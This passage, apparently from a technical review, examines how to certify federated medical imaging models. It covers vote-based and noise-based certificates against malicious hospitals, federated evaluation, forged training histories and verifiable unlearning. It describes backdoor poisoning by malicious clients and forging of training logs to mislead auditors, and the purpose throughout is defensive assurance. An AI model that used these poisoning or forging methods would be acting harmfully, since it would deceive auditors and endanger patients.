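Ordinary accuracy is 93%. Certified accuracy is 85% with one malicious hospital, 70% with two and 0% with three. The certification authority has to decide whether 85% is good enough, and the proof has no bearing on that decision.

### What the vote costs

Each of the five models learns from 2,000 scans instead of 10,000, so it will probably be less accurate than a model trained by all ten hospitals. In tests by Cao and colleagues, using more groups protected against more malicious clients but lowered accuracy when nobody attacked. If each hospital trained its own model, a unanimous vote of the ten models would withstand at least four malicious hospitals, but the hospitals would no longer learn from one another's data.

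Training the group models need not take longer than training a single model. Each client belongs to one group, and in a test on handwritten digits a group's model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, compared with about 1,000 for a single model trained across all clients. The extra work comes after training, when someone has to store all the models and run them on every input. This is manageable for a hospital with five models, but the digit tests used 500.

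FLCert also has a version with overlapping groups. Ten hospitals can form 45 different pairs, with each hospital in nine of them, so one malicious hospital controls 9 of the 45 votes, or 20%, the same share as with five separate pairs. Two malicious hospitals control 17 votes, or 38% instead of 40%, which is a very small gain for nine times as much training. Larger federations have too many possible groups to train them all (100 clients can form about 17 trillion groups of ten), so the server trains a random sample of them and the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

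### Who gets outvoted

If only one of the ten hospitals treats children, only the model trained by that hospital's pair has learned from children's scans. The other four models can outvote it, and a wrong diagnosis reached by a 4 to 1 vote gets the same certificate of stability as a right one. Developers should therefore report certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, separately for each hospital and each rare group.

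The choice of groups also affects the certificate. Cao and colleagues assign clients by a scrambled version of their user ID, so that an attacker can't choose a group. Certified accuracy varied little across 50 random assignments on moderately uneven digit data. But Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARVY-FL* that it can depend heavily on the assignment when clients hold entirely different classes, because a random group may lack some classes.

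In their method, every client first trains briefly and sends an update. The server uses these updates to sort clients by the kind of data they seem to hold, then spreads the clients of each kind across the groups. On image classification tasks, this grouping withstood nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping.

The improvement weakens the guarantee slightly. Cao's proof relies on a malicious client leaving every other group unchanged. If the server forms groups from the clients' updates, one misleading update could change which honest clients train together, so the certificate covers only what clients do after the groups are fixed. The server also has to see each client's first update, which secure aggregation would hide. The ten hospitals could avoid both problems by pairing up before training, using facts they already know, such as the age of their patients and the make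 of their scanners.

### Clipping and noise instead of a vote

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) keeps a single global model. In each round, the server combines the updates as usual, scales down the model's parameter vector if its length exceeds a limit, and adds random noise. After the last round, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model, 1,000 in most of the experiments, and takes their majority answer. The noise makes a model trained with a backdoor harder to distinguish from one trained without it. If the two models are close enough after the noise is added and the majority is large enough, both must give the same answer.

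The certificate is a *radius*, the size of the largest trigger pattern that provably leaves the answer unchanged. If R attackers use identical settings, the radius is proportional to

noise / (R × weight × scaling × local steps × step size × share of poisoned examples)

The weight is each attacker's share in the average, and the scaling is the factor by which the attacker enlarges its update. With two attackers, the radius is therefore half what it would be with one.

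The radius can be small under the settings of the digit experiment. There were 20 clients, and one attacker put the trigger on 5 images in every batch of 100 and enlarged its update tenfold. If at least 70% of the noisy copies predict one digit and at most 10% predict any other, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3. Changing one pixel from black to white has size 1, and changing two has size 1.41, so the certificate covers a trigger of one such pixel but not two. With two attackers, the radius is 0.64, which doesn't cover even one such pixel. Xie and colleagues used a fainter trigger of size 0.1, which is well within both radii. Their calculation for these experiments measures only the pattern, not the changed label.

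The proof rests on several further assumptions:

- All the attackers act together in one round and train honestly in every other round.
- In that round they run the normal training program on poisoned examples and then enlarge the result, instead of inventing an update.
- The loss is convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

The experiments therefore used logistic regression, a single-layer model, on digits, letters and loan records. Xie and colleagues suggest how to extend the analysis to repeated attacks. But the theorem as it stands doesn't cover the ten hospitals, because they take part in every round and would train a neural network.

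Cao and colleagues object that a malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, and so exceed the limit on the size of the backdoor. When they allowed one malicious client to behave in any way, CRFL and plain federated averaging both had a certified accuracy of zero. A zero means that nothing is proved, and CRFL may still stop many real attacks. Xie and colleagues also object to voting, because it can require hundreds of models.

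### Certified accuracy as bad clients increase

The voting idea first appeared in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), which FLCert extends. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports further figures for CRFL.

| Method and source | Malicious clients | Certified accuracy | What they may do |
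|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, *Provably Secure Federated Learning*, digits | 20 of 1,000 | 88% | Anything |
| Voting, Cao and colleagues, digits spread evenly | 100 of 1,000 | 81% | Anything |
| Voting, Cao and colleagues, digits spread unevenly | 100 of 1,000 | 74% | Anything |
| CRFL, *Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation* | 3 of 20 | 69% | Plant a backdoor of limited size |
| CRFL, *Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation* | 4 of 10 | 68% | Plant a backdoor of limited size |
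| CRFL, Cao and colleagues, five datasets | 1 | 0% | Anything |

CRFL appears to tolerate a much larger share of attackers because, as the last column shows, the size of backdoor it covers shrinks as attackers are added. Its certified accuracy may therefore fall only slightly, so an assessor who receives that figure should also ask for the radius.

The voting results don't transfer directly to hospitals either. A hundred clients in 1,000 is the same share as one hospital in ten, but the digit experiments had 500 votes, and digits are easy to learn from a few examples. The closest test in scale used movement data from the phones of 30 people. With 500 overlapping groups of two, some test examples remained certified even when up to eight of the 30 clients were malicious. The developers of a diagnostic model would have to train the five models and count the votes.

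### Small changes to the scan

Certificates against changes to the input are older than federated learning and apply to any finished model. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* applied one of them, *randomized smoothing*, to federated networks. Like the backdoor defence that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, randomized smoothing uses noisy copies of the input. It runs the model on each copy and takes the majority answer. A larger majority means the answer can withstand a larger change to the input.

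Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in each pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and at least 99% of noisy copies give the same diagnosis. Under the standard formula, no change of total size below about 0.58 can alter the majority. In a scan of 500 × 500 pixels, an equal change to every pixel would reach that limit at about 0.1% of the brightness range. The certificate therefore protects against subtle tampering but gives almost no protection against a new scanner, which would probably change most pixels by more than that.

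For a federation, the difficulty lies in measuring certified accuracy over all the patients, because the test scans are inside the hospitals. In this setting, certified accuracy means the share of scans that the model diagnoses correctly and provably continues to diagnose correctly within the chosen radius. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *FedCert*, have each client measure this for the global model on its own data. The server then combines the results:

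estimated certified accuracy = Σ αᵢ × (certified accuracy at client i)

FedCert chooses the weights αᵢ so that the weighted mix of the clients' classes matches the mix expected in use as closely as possible. The obvious alternative, weighting each client by its share of the test data, gives a misleading result when the clients' mix of classes differs from the mix in use.

Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 60% on diseased scans and 90% on healthy ones. Hospital A has 900 test scans, 80% of them diseased, and reports a certified accuracy of 66%. Hospital B has 100 test scans, 20% of them diseased, and reports 84%. If half the scans the model is used on are diseased, its certified accuracy in use will be 75%.

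| Method | Weight for A | Weight for B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of scans | 0.9 | 0.1 | 67.8% |
| By mix of classes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75.0% |

Matching the class proportions removes the error here, but it won't always. In a screening programme where 10% of scans are diseased, no weighted average of A and B has a share of diseased scans that low. The closest weighting uses only B and gives an estimate of 84%, while the true figure is 87%.

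Feature skew causes a more serious error, because the derivation assumes that scans of the same class are alike at every client. If A's old scanner reduced certified accuracy on its diseased scans from 60% to 40%, A would report 50%, and the estimate for an even mix would drop to 67%. That would be 8 points too low for a hospital with B's equipment and 2 points too high for one with A's, where the true figure would be 65%. In tests on two collections of small photographs, FedCert consistently had smaller errors than the methods it was compared with. Each client's result rests on a certificate, but FedCert produces an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum.

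Nguyen and colleagues also assume that the server knows the mix of classes in use, which they consider reasonable because the mix is often uniform. The mix is seldom uniform for diseases, so the hospitals would need to estimate how common the disease is among the patients they expect.

### Certifying the model during training

A server can also use input certificates to catch attacks. In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) simulated 500 clients, 175 of them malicious, and chose five at random in each round. Taking the median of the clients' updates withstands two malicious clients out of five, but almost a quarter of rounds would have three or more. Their server therefore also tests the combined model on its own held-out images and skips the round if the certified results are much worse than before.

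On handwritten digits, two kinds of tampered model passed ordinary tests, with about the same accuracy as an honestly trained model and slightly better results against a standard attack. But when every pixel could change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, both tampered models had a certified accuracy of zero, compared with 91.4% for the honest model.

The guarantee covers only the images that the server checks. Certifying a single image can take seconds, so the server used 1,000 digits or 100 photographs. Zizzo and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows these images can try to make the model robust on them and weak on everything else. The hospitals could make this harder by keeping the test scans secret and changing them regularly. The check needs only the combined model, so it would also work with secure aggregation.

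### Guarantees for hospitals outside the federation

The certificates discussed so far apply to a given scan or to the participating clients. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia) derives bounds for clients that never took part. For new clients from the same population, it uses a classical result on how far scores in a random sample can differ from those in the whole population.

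With ten hospitals and 95% confidence, the usual form of that result has a margin of about 43 percentage points. If all ten hospitals score above 90%, it guarantees only that at least 57% of hospitals in the population do. The earlier calculation for ten successful tests gave 74%, but it applied to one pass mark chosen in advance, while this bound holds for every pass mark at once. With 1,000 clients, the margin shrinks to about 4 points, so such bounds are much more informative for phones than for hospitals. They still hold only if the clients are a random sample.

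Statistical methods can also fail to issue a certificate. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies language models that look up documents before they answer. Its certificate limits the average error among the answers that the system accepts, but doesn't establish that any single answer is true. For a target error of 10%, the method issued no certificate in any test. At 20%, it certified one question-answering dataset when no privacy noise was added, but not another. A simpler way of adding the noise produced certificates, but they were invalid. Some refusals are a good sign for an assessor, since a method that always issues a certificate may not be checking thoroughly.

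### Why local certificates don't survive averaging

It would be convenient if each hospital could certify its own local model and the server could combine the certificates along with the parameters. A very small network shows why this fails. The function relu(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

is always equal to x. The network has two hidden units, each with one weight for its input and one for its output. Swapping the units changes the order of the weights but not the function. Suppose hospital A trains the original network and hospital B the swapped one.

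| Network | Unit 1 (input, output) | Unit 2 (input, output) | Result for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 3 |
| Hospital B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both hospitals could prove that their network gives a positive result for every positive input. The averaged network gives 0 for every input.

If the hospitals start each round from the same global model, their hidden units begin in the same order and usually keep their roles, which is why a shared start helped in the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues. Averaging can still introduce errors, though. Suppose a network with one hidden unit, b × relu(a × x), starts with a = 1 and b = 1 and should return x for positive inputs. If training moves it to a = 2 and b = 0.5 at one hospital and to a = 0.5 and b = 2 at another, both local networks are still exactly right, but their average has a =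 b = 1.25 and returns 1.56x. If training moves the weights less, to a = 1.1 and b = 0.91 at one hospital and the reverse at the other, the error is under 1%. A shared start therefore helps most when local training is short and the hospitals' data is similar.

### Certifying a model drawn at random

In *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport*, Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues (2026) make some use of local results by checking them again after averaging. They study Bayesian networks, in which each parameter has a probability distribution over plausible values. Each client sends its distribution to the server once, and the final model is the average of one random draw from each client's distribution. The certificate is a lower limit on the probability that this model classifies a given image correctly under every small change to the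 image.

Each client divides part of its distribution into boxes that don't overlap. The server takes one box from each client, averages their edges to get a box for the global model, and checks whether every model in that box is safe. If so, it adds the probability of that combination to the certificate.

In a simplified example, two hospitals each train a model with one parameter, and the averaged model is safe if its parameter is at most 1.8. Hospital A's parameter is between 1.0 and 1.2 with probability 0.6, and between 1.2 and 1.4 with probability 0.3. Hospital B's is between 2.0 and 2.2 with probability 0.5, and between 2.2 and 2.4 with probability 0.4.

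| A's box | B's box | Averaged box | Probability | Safe throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.2 | 2.0–2.2 | 1.5–1.7 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1.0–1.2 | 2.2–2.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 1.2–1.4 | 2.0–2.2 | 1.6–1.8 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1.2–1.4 | 2.2–2.4 | 1.7–1.9 | 0.12 | No |

The certificate is 0.30 + 0.24 + 0.15, or 69%. The true probability may be higher, because part of the last box is safe and the boxes leave out 19% of the possible outcomes.

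Mohammadi and colleagues tested small networks on images of digits and clothing, with two, three or five clients that shared a starting model. Averaged over the settings for each dataset and network, the certificates built from local boxes ranged from 22.51% to 46.89%. When the server searched for safe boxes directly in the distribution of the averaged model, the certificates were about 73% to 91%. Both approaches give a valid lower bound on the same probability, so the gap reflects how much is lost by starting from local results. The gap was generally wider when the clients' data differed more, and it grew with the number of clients.

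The local approach would be very difficult with ten hospitals. If each had eight boxes, the limit in these experiments, there would be over a billion combinations to check. If each hospital's boxes covered 90% of its distribution, all ten together would cover only 35%, so the certificate could never exceed that figure.

The experiments also set the spread of each parameter to a tiny fixed value instead of learning it from the data, so the percentages don't measure how uncertain a real hospital's model would be. The most accurate network had 128 hidden units, but a network with 64 had the highest directly certified probability.

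For a medical product, the probability matters mainly before the server makes the draw. Once the hospitals have chosen a model, its answer for a given scan is either safe or unsafe, and the assessor can try to verify that model directly.

### Conditions that somebody else must check

Neither FLCert nor CRFL measures how many clients are malicious. That number has to come from outside evidence, as it does for the breakdown point of robust aggregation, because a vote of 4 to 1 can occur with one malicious hospital or with four. Fixed user IDs stop a client from changing groups, but they don't stop an attacker from registering 10,000 fake phones, whereas the identities of ten hospitals are easy to check.

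These methods also rely on the server to form the groups, add the noise and count the votes honestly, and attested hardware could help to confirm that it does. Separate evidence is needed that the labels are correct, because certified accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, does not reveal errors that the training and test labels share.

Hospitals may also fail together. If one company maintains the training software at three of the ten, a single faulty release creates three bad clients, and a certificate for one malicious hospital no longer applies. If those three hospitals are in different pairs, the fault could corrupt three of the five votes, enough to overturn a unanimous diagnosis. Putting two of them in the same pair would limit the fault to two votes, which is too few to overturn it. The developers therefore need a list of shared suppliers before they form the groups.

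## What the training record adds to evidence about the finished model

No one can tell from a model's parameters which hospitals share a software supplier, or whether an independent reader checked their labels. Developers can provide this information in a *training record*, which documents who took part in training, with what code, in which rounds and with what result. But keeping a record takes effort and can expose private information, so developers may object that an assessor who has the finished model doesn't need one.

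### Is behaviour all that matters?

The objection to examining the training record is that a diagnostic model affects patients only through its answers, and its parameters fix those answers for every possible scan. On this view, two models with identical parameters are equally safe, even if a careful team trained one and a careless team trained the other. The assessor should therefore test the model and ignore its history.

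The point about identical copies holds if safety is the only concern. But if the careless team trained its copy on scans that the patients had not agreed to share, those patients have a complaint that no test of the model can settle, even though the copy gives the same diagnoses.

The conclusion about safety doesn't follow either, because the assessor doesn't know most of the answers that the parameters determine. The number of possible 500 × 500 pixel images with 256 levels of grey has more than 600,000 digits, but an assessor might test only 10,000 images. If a very simple model reports a disease whenever one blood value is above 7, anyone can see how it will behave in every case, and its training history adds nothing. But nobody can predict all the behaviour of a network with 25 million parameters by reading them.

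Tests cover few cases, and some backdoors escape every efficient test, so defenders of training records argue that the record has to supply the missing confidence. Whether it can depends on the fault. Suppose one in 20 federations of this kind has a labelling fault that affects 1 in 100,000 scans. A test on 10,000 random scans that finds no errors lowers the chance of such a fault only from 5% to about 4.5%, because the test would usually miss it. If an expert then rereads every scan in the rare groups, a check that would expose the fault nine times out of ten, and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

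Other faults do not appear in the training record. In the digit experiment by McMahan and colleagues, averaging two properly trained networks produced a bad model, and only testing the averaged model could reveal the problem.

In *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) propose that certification examine the training data, the training process and the model separately. Their example is a malware detector that has to withstand attackers who disguise what their programs do. A check of the training data found no sign of poisoned examples. The check of the training process looked for two protective techniques, randomized smoothing and *adversarial training* (training on disguised examples with correct labels). It found only randomized smoothing, so the detector failed that check.

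Even if the detector resists every attack in testing, the missing technique is a reason to expect weakness against attacks the testers did not think of. But a different technique might protect the detector just as well, and a rigid checklist that required the missing one would then reject a good model.

### Different data can produce the same model

An assessor who has all of a model's parameters still can't tell which data produced them. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and training sets it to the mean of the data. The datasets {1, 3} and {2, 2} both give x = 2, so the assessor can't tell from x which one the developers used.

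Saved models from earlier in training don't help an auditor tell the datasets {1, 3} and {2, 2} apart. If the loss is half the average squared distance between the model's parameter x and the data, its slope is x − 2 for both datasets. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.5, training passes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 on either one. Developers who trained on {1, 3} could show an auditor {2, 2}, and every step would be consistent with it.

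Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that different data can also produce nearly the same training path for a neural network. They call the substitution *forging*. It works because each training step follows the average slope over a batch of examples, and the averages of large batches resemble one another. If σ² is the total variance of the slope between single examples, the chance that the average over b random examples misses the overall mean by ε or more is at most

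σ² / (bε²)

With σ = 1, b = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this chance is at most 1%. Two independent batches then give slopes within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time, even if they share no examples. A forger can also try many batches and keep the best match.

The main theorem of Thudi and colleagues concerns a developer who can choose the batch size and collect unlimited new data. For any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one whose training steps can all be reproduced, within that tolerance, from a completely different dataset. A hospital with 1,000 scans and fixed batches of 50 doesn't have that freedom, so the theorem doesn't show that it could forge its training history. The experiments are more worrying. The researchers trained a small digit-recognition network and replaced batches that contained a particular image with batches that didn't. With batches of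 1,000, the forged step differed from the original by only about 10⁻⁶. When they drew the replacements from a pool of 1,000 images, the difference was still below 10⁻⁴.

They conclude that neither a model nor a log of its training steps can prove that the developers left certain data out. Developers can make a checkable claim only about their procedure, such as "we ran this program on this dataset", and an outsider has to be able to audit that procedure.

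### Would an auditor notice a forged history?

An auditor who repeats a training step expects the result to differ slightly from the record because of rounding, so a forgery succeeds only if its difference is no larger than rounding could explain. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the differences produced by honest repetition and by forgery. For a digit-recognition network with batches of 100, honest repetitions differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same graphics processor and 10⁻⁷ on another type. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced differences at least 10,000 times as large as the largest from honest repetition.

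Replacing one example is easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same. In one low-precision number format, some of these forgeries produced differences no larger than those that arise honestly. But a forger has to replace the example every time training used it, and the match tends to be poor early in training, when the model has not yet learned the example and the example's gradient is large. An auditor who repeats many steps would therefore probably catch the known attacks.

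The auditor still has to choose a tolerance. Suliman and colleagues found that honest results from two types of processor can differ by as much as 10⁻⁶, about the same as the error in Thudi's best forgeries. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would reject some honest developers, while 10⁻⁶ might admit some forgers. Baluta and colleagues argue that an auditor should accept no difference. An exact match is possible on the original hardware and software if the developers switch off optimisations that change the order of the arithmetic. Suliman and colleagues consider this rule unrealistic in general but perhaps necessary for medical models. Ten hospitals could follow it by recording their exact hardware and keeping one machine of each type.

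Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason why close forgeries are scarce. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of possible data points whose slope matches a target within ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which the data can change with little effect on the slope. With d = 12 and r = 2, halving ε makes this limit 32 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues infer that a forger would need unusual data, which statistical tests could detect. Their inference is less convincing for the forgeries in Thudi's experiments, which used ordinary digits from the original dataset.

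The hospitals can make forging much harder by committing to the evidence in advance, since these forgers all rewrite the history after training. Once the dataset roots are public and shared random numbers set the order of the scans, nobody can substitute a batch without contradicting the record. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs of data removal that are designed to resist forging.

Even a record made in advance is better evidence that training used a scan than that it didn't. A hospital can prove that a particular file was in its committed dataset. But the same scan saved with different compression has a different fingerprint, so showing that one file is absent doesn't prove that the patient's data is absent. The initial model may also have been trained on that scan before round 1.

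### What the record should contain

A useful record links each claim in the assurance case to something an assessor can check. For the ten hospitals, it might have these entries:

| Entry | Claim it supports | Obstacle to keeping or using it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in each round, with their weights and approvals | Which hospitals contributed to the model | Participation may itself be confidential |
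| Fingerprints of the code, settings and global model | The released model came from the recorded training | Someone must also keep the files |
| Root of each hospital's dataset | The hospital used the same scans and labels throughout | Someone must keep the scans |
| Commitment to each update | An update disclosed later is the one the hospital sent | Secure aggregation hides the update from the server |
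| Attestations or proofs of training | The agreed program produced the update | Special hardware or long computing times |
| Clipped and rejected updates, with reasons | The server did not quietly exclude a hospital | With secure aggregation, the server sees at most whether a proof passed |
| Test results for each hospital and model version | How well the model did on the tested scans | Results for tiny groups may identify patients |

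Developers can easily overlook the entry for clipped and rejected updates. If they omit it, the record could list the children's hospital in all 200 rounds without showing that the server had shrunk or discarded most of its updates.

A federation of this size can store its updates without serious difficulty. An update with 25 million parameters takes up about 100 MB, so ten hospitals produce 200 GB of updates in 200 rounds, and the 2,000 fingerprints add 64 kB. Privacy is a bigger problem, because someone could use the stored updates to reconstruct scans. The hospitals could share the fingerprints with one another while each keeps its own updates, encrypted and with an agreed deletion date.

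Fingerprints can also reveal the records they were made from. If a record contains only a patient's age, sex and diagnosis, an outsider could fingerprint every combination and look for a match. Adding a secret random number to each record before fingerprinting it prevents this. Kotevska and colleagues warn that an audit log can leak information if someone copies it into a general analytics system. The developers should therefore decide who may read each entry and how long to keep it.

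### Signed records in practice

Few medical projects have had the basic controls that such a record depends on. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier review of 89 methods for federated learning in healthcare, 87 of which did not authenticate the participating machines. Their own system, FLA³, checks before every round that the study's approval is still valid, that each hospital belongs to the study and that its role allows it to train. If any of this information is missing, the system refuses the request.

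FLA³ writes each decision to a file that accepts only new entries, and it can sign each entry so that any later edit is detectable. Zhang and colleagues installed the system at five institutions in Britain, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. They also ran 47 test requests, including attempts to get round the rules with missing or malformed information, and the system made the expected decision every time. They wrote both the tests and the software that makes the decisions, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

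These signed entries show who had permission to train, which is useful if an ethics approval expires during a study, but they don't show what a hospital computed. To record that, the developers could use ExclaveFL's hardware-signed records, which add little to the training time, or zero-knowledge proofs, which are much slower. George and colleagues point out that an auditor who has a round's public messages can recheck its proofs later without seeing any private data.

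Signatures reveal edited log entries but not missing ones. If each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. Whoever controls the file could still remove the latest entries or rewrite the whole chain, so other parties need copies. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the server's operator and one or two clients run a shared blockchain to store the fingerprints, with the encrypted files kept elsewhere. The paper rates the overhead as high, because the parties must agree on every entry. Ten hospitals could get much of the benefit by each keeping a copy of the log and comparing the latest fingerprint after every round.

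### When a new round makes a new model

Suppose an authority certifies the global model after round 200, and the hospitals then run round 201. The parameters change, so the authority has not assessed the new model, but some of the evidence it gathered still applies.

| Evidence for version 200 | Use for version 201 |
|---|---|
| Record of rounds 1 to 200 | Still valid, with an entry added for round 201 |
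| Independent check of the labels | Still valid while the dataset roots are unchanged |
| Attestations and proofs of training | Still valid for the old rounds, but round 201 needs its own |
| Reasons to expect at most one bad hospital | Valid only if staff, software and suppliers are unchanged |
| Test scores for each hospital | The hospitals must repeat the tests |
| Certificates for particular scans | Someone must recalculate them |

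Two versions of a model can have the same average score but make different errors. Suppose both versions are wrong on 60 of 1,000 test scans, but the new one corrects 25 old errors and makes 25 new ones. If 20 of the new errors are at one hospital with 100 test scans, and none of the corrected ones are, accuracy there has fallen by 20 percentage points. The assessor should compare the two versions scan by scan to find such changes.

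Reusing the same test scans can also overstate the released model's accuracy. If the hospitals test 20 versions on the same 1,000 scans and release the one with the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck. If every version had a true accuracy of 94% and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 95.4%. Versions of one model share many errors, so the real effect would be smaller. Testing each release on some fresh scans would limit it.

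These are good reasons to keep version 200 in use while training continues and to release new versions only occasionally. Kotevska and colleagues recommend tying every claim to a specific workflow version and a period of validity. Whether the law requires a new approval for the changed model is a separate question.

### A hospital that leaves at round 120

Suppose hospital 10 takes part from round 1 and withdraws at the end of round 120. The other nine can continue without it, but the current model still reflects its scans. Whether this matters depends on why it left. If its contract simply ended, the parties may have agreed that the model can stay as it is. If it had mislabelled its scans, or its patients withdrew their consent, the remaining hospitals may have to remove its influence from the model, which researchers call *federated unlearning*.

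The server can't just subtract the hospital's updates, as a one-parameter example shows. Suppose hospital 10's loss is 0.5(x − 10)² and the other nine hospitals each have loss 0.5x². In every round, each hospital takes one gradient step of size 0.5, and the server averages the results. Starting from x = 0, the model settles at 1, whereas it would have stayed at 0 without hospital 10.

Over 120 rounds, hospital 10's updates move the average by +54.1 in total, and the other nine hospitals' updates move it by −53.1. Subtracting hospital 10's share would leave the model at −53.1, far from the correct value of 0. The other hospitals had been correcting for hospital 10, so their updates depend on it too. *PrivEraserVerify* (2026) gives this entanglement as the reason direct removal is difficult.

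Exact removal means retraining without hospital 10. Since it took part in round 1, the only saved model free of its influence is the initial one, so the remaining nine hospitals have to repeat all 120 rounds. If it had joined in round 80, they could have restarted from the model saved after round 79. They should also reconsider any settings, such as the clipping limit, that they chose using hospital 10's data.

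Thudi and colleagues describe how to make exact removal take less computation by training separate models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers. If the ten hospitals had trained five models in pairs, as they would for the voting certificate, hospital 10 would have influenced only one model. Hospital 10's partner could retrain that model alone, or the federation could drop the model and lose one vote.

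Nguyen and colleagues consider full retraining impractical in federations because it is costly and clients may no longer be available. That is convincing for phones and very large models, but nine hospitals with contracts and saved datasets can probably manage it. Time may be a tighter limit, since Nguyen and colleagues note that European data protection law allows one month to act on an erasure request, with up to two more in complex cases.

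### Removal without retraining

*Approximate unlearning* is meant to reach a similar result with less work. The simplest method is to continue training without the hospital. In the one-parameter example, x halves in every round, so ten more rounds bring it from 1 to about 0.001. This works because the updates from the other nine hospitals all move x towards 0. If hospital 10 had been the only one with scans of a rare implant, the others might have no data that would overwrite what the model learned from those scans.

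The server can instead estimate the correction from stored updates. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes CFRU, a method for recommendation systems that rolls back the departing client's updates in a sample of important rounds, then estimates how much those updates had affected the rest of the training. Such methods need a record of individual updates, which a server that uses secure aggregation doesn't have. Storing the updates also conflicts with the purpose of the removal, because they may reveal the scans the hospital wants the others to forget. If the hospitals delete the updates after the correction, nobody can recheck the calculation.

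The leaving hospital may also doubt that the server will carry out its removal request. According to *EFU* (2025), existing methods offer no guarantee that it will. The paper proposes that the client instead send an encrypted correction that the server can't distinguish from an ordinary update. This protects the hospital from an uncooperative server, but the remaining hospitals can't easily check that the hidden correction is harmless.

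Nguyen and colleagues list five goals for checking a removal: the target's influence should be gone, the work prompt, the agreed procedure followed by the server, the other clients' contributions intact, and the removal reversible. These goals conflict. For instance, reversing a removal requires saved material that someone could use to restore the forgotten data's influence.

| Method of checking | What it can show | What it leaves open |
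|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The server ran the agreed removal program | Whether the program removes all the influence |
| Attested hardware | The approved removal program was loaded | Whether it finished without interference |
| Signed log | When the request arrived and what the server recorded | Whether the server's calculation was right |
| Testing the model | Whether the model still reacts to chosen examples | What else it retains |

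Tests of whether a model has forgotten a client's data often use markers. In VeriFi, the leaving client plants markers in the model and later checks whether the model still responds to them. *Forgetting to Witness* (2026) argues that marker tests using backdoors can confirm only that the model has lost the backdoor, not that it has lost everything it learned from the marked examples. These tests also require someone to plant a backdoor on purpose, which is a problem for a diagnostic model.

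A dishonest operator can also prepare for the test. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) assumes an operator who can alter logs or adjust the final model until it passes. Comparing the model with a retrained one would be a better test of its behaviour, but if the hospitals have a retrained model, they can use that instead.

Thudi's result also shows that even identical parameters wouldn't prove that the operator had removed anything. If the concern is hospital 10's bad labels, a model that behaves exactly like one trained without them is good enough, but patients who want to know whether the hospitals stopped using their data need evidence about the procedure. For ten hospitals, retraining from the start with a signed record is the most convincing response to both concerns.

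### An assurance case for the ten hospitals

Suppose instead that no hospital leaves and the federation completes 200 rounds. The hospitals use attested hardware, let the server's operator read and store their updates, and limit the length of each update. The developers' top-level claim is that version 200 is safe enough to pick out adult chest scans for a second reading at the hospitals that trained it.

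| Claim | Evidence | Assumption without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor has the model that the hospitals trained | Signed record from the joint random start to version 200 | The hospitals did not all collude to replace the record |
| Every hospital ran the agreed program on its committed scans | 2,000 hardware-signed records of local training | Nobody extracted a signing key |
| The labels are sound | An independent expert reread 100 random scans per hospital and every scan in the listed rare groups | The expert and the hospitals' doctors don't overlook the same tumours |
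| One bad hospital could do only limited harm | Limit on update length, and an exercise in which an independent team planted backdoors | At most one hospital is bad, and it uses no new kind of attack |
| The model is accurate enough at every hospital | Independent tests on 500 new adult scans per hospital, with margins of error | Future patients and scanners resemble those in the tests |
| The hospitals will notice and trace serious faults | Monthly review of missed tumours, and stored updates | None of the faults is too rare for the review to reveal |

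The last column records each gap as an explicit remaining risk, as Kotevska and colleagues advise, so that nobody mistakes it for an oversight. The gap in the claim about a bad hospital is probably the most serious. Contracts and site visits make a second bad hospital less likely, but the backdoor exercise covers only the attacks the team tried.

The wording of the top-level claim reduces what the evidence has to prove. A doctor has already read every scan once, so the model is an extra check for tumours, not the only one. The claim also excludes children and hospitals outside the federation, for whom the table offers no evidence. The same table would be much too weak to support replacing the first reader with the model.

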